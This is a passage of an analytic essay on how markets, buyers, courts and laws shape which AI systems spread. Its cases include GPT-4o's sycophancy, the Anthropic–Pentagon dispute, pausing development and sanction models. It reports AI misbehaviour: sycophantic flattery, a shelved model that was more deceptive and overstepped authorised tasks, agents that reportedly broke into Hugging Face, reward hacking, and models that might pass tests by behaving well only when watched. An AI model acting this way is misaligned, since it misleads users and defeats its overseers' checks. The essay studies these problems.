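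The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It had been watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but it didn't say how much each counted in the decision. Three days is too short for many subscriptions to lapse, so lost revenue can hardly have been the main reason. OpenAI may have expected to lose customers later, or it may have disliked the result, since its guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, so research on detecting a fault changed what the company was willing to sell.

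In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially attributed the model's sycophancy to paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if people eventually tire of flattery.

Later events suggest that some buyers don't. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, it acknowledged that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, but had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that many customers protested again in February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold.

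These customers wanted a warm model, which isn't necessarily a dishonest one. They weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That would be half a million people if ChatGPT had 500 million users, as it did each week in April 2025. The percentage probably understates the demand for warmth, because newer models also offered some of what people liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI had used these customers' feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

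### What people choose when they can compare

In an international survey about what people expect from AI, cited by Naveed and Fain (2026) in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain tested whether people like a truthful assistant when they encounter one. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions: one told it to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully when appropriate, one told it to be mildly sycophantic, one told it to be strongly sycophantic, and one did not change its personality.

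Before involving any people, they measured how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion and how often it answered factual questions correctly when a simulated user kept pushing a different answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure | Ratings from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | Higher |
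| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | No clear difference from the ordinary version |

About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Flattery beyond the ordinary level did not clearly improve ratings. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so a small preference could have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that a company would gain little by making its chatbot more sycophantic than chatbots already are, and may lose something by making it much less sycophantic.

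In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk to three unlabelled AIs: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. All three had the same instructions about tone, so warmth alone doesn't explain the result. People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice.

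So buyers do notice the difference, and many knowingly give up some objectivity for comfort. But 45 percent chose one of the other two AIs, enough to support a large business. If a company offers everyone the same default personality, it will probably be the one most people prefer. If it offers several, people who want candour can get it, but people who want to hear that they're right can get that too, including those whom flattery harms most.

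Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether people tire of flattery. Every other day for three weeks, participants discussed topics such as relationships and careers with the same kind of AI. Those with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than the others did, and felt increasingly understood over time. They also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A company that measured only satisfaction with its chatbot would have missed this decline, so OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction may not be enough. The study was still short compared with how long some people keep a chatbot as a companion. Surveys cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that 12 percent of American teenagers and over 20 percent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

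People other than the user can be worse off too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic AI rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. That person might have got an apology if the AI had been more balanced, but wasn't a customer and so couldn't rate it.

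Cheng and colleagues also found sycophancy across 11 leading models, including open-weight ones from Meta and DeepSeek. On average, the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They said the user was not at fault in half of a set of cases where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Competition among these developers had not eliminated sycophancy by late 2025.

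Some people do lose trust in a chatbot that flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped believing ChatGPT's judgments because it would approve of anything. But only about 1.3 percent of the discussions examined raised this problem, and other users valued the support. Most of this evidence concerns opinions and personal advice, and people might well be less forgiving of a chatbot that agreed with their mistakes on a tax return.

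### A government that refused the restrictions

The clearest case of a large buyer rejecting a developer's limits is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which describes them as largely undisputed.

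American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human direction. The defence department still gave Anthropic a high security clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. But that autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

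Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 27 February. After Amodei refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that OpenAI took over a Pentagon deal of up to $200 million.

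Two courts have disagreed about the government's reason for excluding Anthropic, so this may not be the case of a market punishing restraint that it appears to be. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The court noted that the department had praised Claude for two years while the same limits were in force, and that an official wrote "we are very close here" about a contract even after Hegseth's order. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority found that the exclusion rested on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not on its opinions. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic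 might redesign Claude to not do what the department needed. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

If the California court is right, a developer could perhaps have kept the same limits by arguing for them quietly. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI said it had secured the safeguards Anthropic wanted, although Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". If the appeals court is right, Anthropic lost the customer because of the restrictions themselves.

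The department was not objecting to anything Claude had done. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and could not see how the department used the model. It also could not change or switch off a copy it had already delivered. But the department would want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the appeals court, which would not expect the military to use systems "trapped in amber". The department was therefore worried about a developer's ability to give a model lasting values, which much safety research tries to achieve.

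The department had few ways to settle that worry by examining the model. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before use, mostly by giving it realistic prompts and checking its answers. The government still described Claude as a black box, and conceded in the California case that it was no riskier than any other model. Because the government couldn't tell the products apart by inspecting them, it judged the company instead. Better tools for checking what a model will do would have reduced the need to trust the developer, whichever side was right about Anthropic.

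The ban also had limits. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with valuable cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. A buyer may put up with a supplier it distrusts if the product is good enough, so a developer with a strong lead can keep restrictions that a weaker one can't. This was a single, highly political dispute, so it is weak evidence of how other governments would behave.

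### The customers who switched to Claude

Many consumers took the opposite view from the Pentagon. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimates that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February, the day OpenAI announced its deal, as on the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude's American downloads rose 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent on the 28th. On 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

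These people were apparently rewarding a company for protecting others, since few of them can have expected an autonomous weapon to target them. Some also paid, and Claude's subscription revenue through the app rose by about 60 percent in two days. When the Washington appeals court declined in April to suspend the ban, it noted evidence that Anthropic's refusal had benefited the company financially, according to an extract published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes.

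The change mattered a great deal to Anthropic but very little to OpenAI, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily American users increased by about 27 percent over three days. If the 60-to-1 ratio held in the United States, that increase equalled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's audience there. ChatGPT's daily use in the United States was about 2 percent lower than a week earlier.

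Politics may not explain all of Claude's rise either. Claude had climbed from 124th to roughly the top thirty in the American App Store during the month before the deadline, before it reached first place. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that the web-traffic firm Similarweb warned that wider interest in AI tools might have contributed. 9to5Mac later described Claude's time at the top as brief. The available figures cover only a few days, so they can't show how many people stayed.

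Consumers could react only because both sides argued in public, so nobody had to test a model to learn that Anthropic had refused a contract. If the company had quietly accepted the new terms, its customers would have seen the same Claude on their phones and had no reason to leave. The episode is evidence that people will sometimes reward restraint on behalf of strangers, but a developer can't count on that reward for the many decisions that never reach the news.

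### Businesses

Firms have more reason than most consumers to check an AI's work, and more money to do it with, but the dispute mainly shows how business customers respond to pressure from another customer. After the ban, more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic, expressing fear and confusion about being associated with the company. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that members had ended contracts and were having to redesign products.

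Most of these details come from Anthropic's own statements to the court, though the government didn't dispute them. None of the firms is on record complaining about how Claude behaved. They were worried about losing government business, so one powerful buyer had a large effect on what other buyers chose. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

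The total loss is uncertain. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but a company asking a judge for help has reason to stress the worst case. In public, Amodei said the vast majority of customers would be unaffected. In late March, the California court suspended the measures it was reviewing, before most of the predicted damage could occur.

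Ordinary purchasing decisions probably depend more on whether the product does the job. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix this. The agency presumably had good reasons for its requests, so the change made Claude better aligned with its user.

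But the example also shows that refusals are the safety behaviour professional buyers notice most easily. A refusal interrupts someone's work, and the seller soon hears about it. OpenAI, too, listed unnecessary refusals and preachy answers among the complaints it was addressing in January 2026. When a guardrail prevents a leak or a lawsuit, nobody writes to the seller, because nothing has happened. Customers will therefore tend to ask for fewer guardrails, even when the existing ones are worth having, unless someone measures what those guardrails prevent.

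Reward hacking is even harder for a buyer to notice. The Pentagon dispute can't show whether firms abandon a model that does it, since nobody accused Claude of reward hacking there. Total sales wouldn't show this either, because a new coding model may cheat more than the old one but also be faster, cheaper and better at difficult problems, so customers could dislike the cheating and still buy it. We would need to know what firms did when they learned of the cheating and had an equally capable alternative at the same price.

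### Open-weight models

A ChatGPT customer who dislikes refusals can complain or leave. Someone with an open-weight model can retrain it, or download a version with the safety training already removed. The average user's preferences therefore matter much less. Even if 99 percent of users want the safety training, one person can publish a version without it for the other 1 percent to use.

Download counts are a poor measure of that demand. A single download can serve thousands of people or go unused, and safety researchers download altered models too. Counts also don't distinguish a novelist whose usual model refuses to write violent scenes from someone planning a crime.

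Some of the demand is harmful. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models. The low price may attract them as much as any lack of guardrails, so we can't tell from the report how many would pay more for a model that never refused. The companies they break into bear the losses but don't choose the model.

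## How much freedom competition leaves to developers and governments

Developers and governments, as well as buyers, help decide which AI systems spread. A developer can hold back a model that customers would have bought, and a government can ban it. How long either can keep doing this depends on how strong selection is. Managers' good intentions would hardly matter if giving up 5 percent of its output soon bankrupted a company, but managers have room to pursue other goals if companies can lag far behind their competitors for decades.

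### How long inefficient firms survive

Factories differ widely in productivity even within a narrow industry, such as saw blades. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares them by total factor productivity, which is how much they make from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials. In the average American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Research cited in the paper found average ratios of over 5 to 1 in China and India.

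These productivity gaps also last. A factory that is 10 percent more productive than its industry this year will typically be 6 to 8 percent more productive next year. More productive factories are more likely to survive in almost every country and period that economists have studied, but much less productive ones survive too. If the American factory at the 90th percentile gave up 5 percent of its output, it would still be 1.82 times as productive as the one at the 10th.

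Efficiency is also only part of what keeps a factory open. Most studies measure output by revenue, which makes a factory with high prices look efficient. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this by using separate data on prices and quantities for products that hardly differed between producers, such as sugar, white bread and cardboard boxes. Factories that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so customers got some of the benefit. Survival depended on profit, and therefore on demand as well as efficiency. A shift in demand for a factory's goods affected its survival four times as much as an equal shift in its physical productivity, according to *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012).

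If AI markets work the same way, a system that customers strongly prefer can survive being somewhat less efficient, whether it is honest or flattering.

Pollution control is a rough parallel to the alignment cost, since it also makes a firm give up output for other people's benefit. Syverson and two colleagues studied data from 1972 to 1993 on American factories in heavily polluting industries. Stricter rules applied in counties that exceeded federal limits on air pollution, and they reduced the productivity of surviving factories there by 4.8 percent on average. Competitors in cleaner counties didn't have to follow these rules, yet many of the affected factories evidently stayed in business. But the figure leaves out the factories that closed, and a small loss of output can be a large loss of profit. A company with sales of $100 and costs of $90 would lose nearly half its profit if its output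 fell by 4.8 percent and its costs stayed the same.

There is good reason to expect less slack in AI, because customers can reach a model from anywhere. Syverson compared 443 industries and found smaller productivity gaps where customers could switch more easily between producers. Concrete, for example, is expensive to transport, so a bad plant can survive if there is no other nearby. In places where many plants compete, the worst ones are better.

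AI models are also easier to copy than factories. The best concrete plant in the country can't supply everybody, but a successful model can run in as many data centres as its owner can pay for. Know-how is hard to copy from one factory to another. In a car factory that Syverson and colleagues studied, much of what workers learned soon became part of the plant itself, so a second shift started with fewer defects than the first shift was making at the time. Competing factories got none of this benefit. An AI model's skills are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can copy them exactly.

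### How closely AI developers compete

Training a frontier model takes huge data centres and scarce specialists, so few companies attempt it. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a customer who dislikes every American company's restrictions can use a slightly older Chinese model that anyone may modify.

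The market for running models has become less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measures concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly like going from two equal companies to five. Prices of the cheapest models have halved about every 1.1 years. But prices of the most capable models show no such steady fall, which suggests that their buyers care more about quality.

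Other evidence that competition leaves developers some freedom is weaker than it looks. *State of AI* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among models from many companies, and found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it doesn't show that a company could raise its prices without losing many customers.

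Later traffic on OpenRouter suggests that buyers do switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, whose parameters are secret, had about 80 percent of the traffic in mid-2025, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had only 23 percent. The second figure leaves out other companies' closed models, but that omission is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. Total use of the four developers' models still rose because the whole market was growing, so a lineage can lose a large share of a growing market and still earn enough to pay for its successors.

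OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or apps such as ChatGPT. Large companies that have tested a model within their own systems probably switch more slowly. In consumer apps, the developer usually moves everyone to its new model on the day of release. Most of those users never choose a model, so the developer largely decides which one they use.

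### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it seems to have lost about a month of sales.

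Alignment tests made this decision possible, but OpenAI had no automated test for sycophancy when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would sacrifice much to protect people who aren't its customers, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product for customers too. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and a second incident would have been expensive.

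Anthropic's decision that November to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, looks more like a sacrifice. The company moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later. Amodei said it wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

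Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, calculated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they suspect their model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic continued its other research during the delay.

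Both could be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead, even if it barely changes when the world reaches dangerous capabilities. The forecast also doesn't cover how the delayed model will turn out. If 100 more people working on alignment make it noticeably more honest, and its successors inherit the improvement, the delay will have achieved much more than the 2 or 3 days gained.

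Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This has a larger effect than a single delay because the wait repeats with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and 60-day waits by 126. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm that group's figures.

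Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Investors didn't seem to mind, however. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets immediately punish any restraint.

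In February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction by dropping its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

A company can accept a short delay and still refuse to promise an open-ended one. If its lead is small, it can choose to wait six weeks when it knows roughly how much of that lead it will lose. If it promises to stop until a model is safe, it might lose the whole lead, and the promise would matter most when it was hardest to keep. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government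 to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once.

Amodei thinks a developer can also change what its competitors do. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few had done so, other companies became much more interested in those practices. If this is right, skilled workers, like customers, select among developers, and they can see things that customers can't. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

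### When sanctions help and when they hurt

Competitors who can't trust one another's promises might accept a penalty for breaking them. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) worked out when penalties would help. In their model, teams race to be first to build a powerful AI system. Each team can take safety precautions or skip them to work faster, and teams tend to imitate whoever is doing well. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

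The calculation is simplest when the race is short and the prize is much larger than anything the teams earn along the way. Let *s* be how many times faster a careless team works, and *p* the chance that carelessness ruins its project. Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams also share it, but they get there *s* times as fast, and the model counts payoff per unit of time. Each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. Both teams are therefore better off being careful if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

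*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a careless team that races a careful one takes the whole prize. Suppose half of all teams are careless. A careful team gets half the prize when it meets another careful team and nothing otherwise. A careless team gets *s*(1 − *p*) times the whole prize against a careful team and half as much against a careless one. Care pays better only if 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

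If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all teams took precautions, but skipping them still spreads.

| Chance that carelessness ruins a project | Payoff when both are careless (both careful = 1) | What spreads | Effect of sanctions on careless teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | Carelessness | Harmful, by the model's measure |
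| 50% | 0.75 | Carelessness | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.15 | Care | Unnecessary |

The result in the table's top row depends on whose losses are counted. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hits every team in the race, but the payoffs still leave out everyone outside it. At a 20 percent risk, two careless teams gain a fifth more than careful ones would. If each disaster also caused bystanders losses equal to the value of the prize, those losses would exceed that gain. Sanctions would therefore be worthwhile at much lower risks than the table suggests for an AI system that could help people build weapons.

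A regulator would also need to know roughly what *p* is, the chance that a particular way of building AI leads to disaster, and nobody does. Estimating it is a job for safety research, so the case for sanctions depends partly on the results of that research.

Later work by the same group compared penalties and rewards. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), a team could slow down a careless competitor only by slowing itself too. This reduced carelessness in some conditions but held back useful innovation in others. Rewarding careful teams with extra speed avoided holding back innovation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), teams chose whether to sign a safety pledge, and only those that signed and then broke it were penalised. This led to good outcomes in all the short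 races Han and colleagues considered. Anthropic's commitment to pause was also voluntary, but nobody could penalise the company for dropping it.

### Laws, and the tests they depend on

A law can change which AI systems the market selects by making some of them unprofitable to sell. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These apps do what their users want, and the people in the pictures weren't customers, so competition gave companies no reason to stop selling them. An inspector can tell whether an app breaks the ban by trying it, so the ban should work without new safety research, at least against companies that sell openly in Europe. It will do little to stop people who run altered open-weight models at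 home.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 depends more on research. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but only researchers can find out whether those tests would catch a model that behaves well when it notices it is being tested. If the tests are poor, a company can still pass its audit by running them as promised, and a competitor that pays more for better tests gains nothing.

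Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none was law in early December 2026 (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

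Blocking a model depends most heavily on good tests, because someone has to decide which models are too dangerous. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its decisions to be contested, since the science of risk assessment is immature. Without good tests, officials may judge the developer instead of the model, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Heavy penalties based on poor judgments can also favour systems that only appear aligned, according to Lo and Zhao.

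Liability requires less foresight, because a court can wait until harm has occurred. It also protects third parties, whose safety customers have little reason to pay for. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, but he thinks liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. No company could pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter companies from risking one. Safety research still affects how well liability works. Reasonable care depends partly on which tests a careful company could have run, so an inexpensive new test for deception might raise the legal standard for every developer, including those that didn't want to use it.

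Other rules don't require anyone to judge a model's alignment. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research than block models one by one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Officials would only need to measure computing power or capabilities, which is easier than detecting hidden motives. But these rules slow careful and careless developers alike. They put more time between generations of models without changing the disadvantage an aligned system has in each one, so they are useful mainly if people use the extra time to reduce that disadvantage.

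Governments can sometimes act without waiting for new laws. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). Companies can also influence governments. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By the end of November, Amodei was publicly calling for the government to have the power to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

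### Governments that no longer need their people

Barnett's advice to worry about institutions more than developers' values assumes that institutions will keep serving people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does the work and companies that own AI pay the taxes, the government loses those reasons to look after its citizens. If AI also does the policing, officials have less to fear from a revolt.

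A country that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind competitors that didn't, so even leaders who wanted to keep people in charge would feel pressure to hand over more decisions to AI. Each institution could also weaken the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to win political favours, and governments could then remove laws that protect people's influence. All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anybody, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence.

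Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Governments don't need their labour, but many support them generously because they vote. Norway also remained a democracy after it found oil, even though oil gave its government a large income that didn't depend on ordinary workers. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions, and many countries that found oil under an autocrat are still autocracies. This suggests that legal rights can outlast the economic conditions that produced them, provided people secure those rights early. It is less clear whether the rights would last if almost everyone became economically unnecessary at once.

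Selection among states is also weaker than selection among firms. Poor and badly governed countries rarely disappear, so a country could probably keep human judges and officials for a long time even if they were slower than AI. Military competition is the exception, because leaders respond to what they fear a rival might do. In the AI race, that fear already limits how long governments think they can wait. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

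Aligned AI could help people resist this kind of decline. A citizen with a trustworthy AI adviser might notice that a new law reduced her influence and find others who objected. The advice would be valuable only if the AI served her rather than the company or ministry that supplied it. This reply to Kulveit and colleagues therefore depends on technical alignment, which they assume is insufficient.

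### Changing the economy's goals first

If competition for growth pushes companies and states towards dangerous AI, another answer is to stop pursuing growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't expect AI to reflect human values when the economy that produces it doesn't. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing and a healthy environment instead of a larger national income.

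The central idea of O'Neill and colleagues is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without maximising any of them. An AI told to maximise economic output might treat everything else as a means to more output. One told to ensure everyone has enough food, housing and education, within environmental limits, would have less reason to go to extremes. They would also cap data centres' energy use, turn the leading AI companies into not-for-profit bodies and perhaps have governments develop AI together, as they do physics at CERN. They prefer specialised tools to agents that act on their own.

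Some institutional changes would reduce competitive pressure. A joint international laboratory would have no competitor to beat, and a company without shareholders might find it easier to delay a model. But changing a developer's legal form is not enough. Anthropic is already a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it still races. OpenAI began as a non-profit and found that it needed investors' money to keep up.

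O'Neill and colleagues also overstate how directly an economy's goals become an AI's goals. They write that developing general AI in a growing economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. In practice, companies train models to answer questions, write code and pass tests. The economy then influences which of these models spread, but this shapes AI goals more slowly and less exactly than training does. A model can be honest even if its developer cares only about money, as long as honesty sells or the law requires it.

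A better goal doesn't remove the technical problem either. A system told to ensure that every child receives an education might change the attendance records instead, if that were easier. Soviet factories had production targets instead of a profit motive, and managers still met them by producing unusable goods. Somebody would have to build an AI that pursued the outcome the target was meant to measure, and check that it did.

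The hardest problem is timing. O'Neill and colleagues want countries to change their economic goals before general AI arrives, and they note that forecasters in April 2026 expected it around 2032. Few countries have shown any wish to give up growth, and one that did so alone would face the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A traditional objection to planned economies is that no planner could do all the necessary calculations. O'Neill and colleagues reply that general AI might be able to, but countries would then be relying on the AI to run the economy that was supposed to make it safe.

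Some of their proposals don't need a new economic system. For example, a government could cap data centres' energy use next year without deciding whether growth is good or testing whether any model is honest. But developers could build elsewhere, so a national cap would slow the race only if other countries with large data centres adopted one too.
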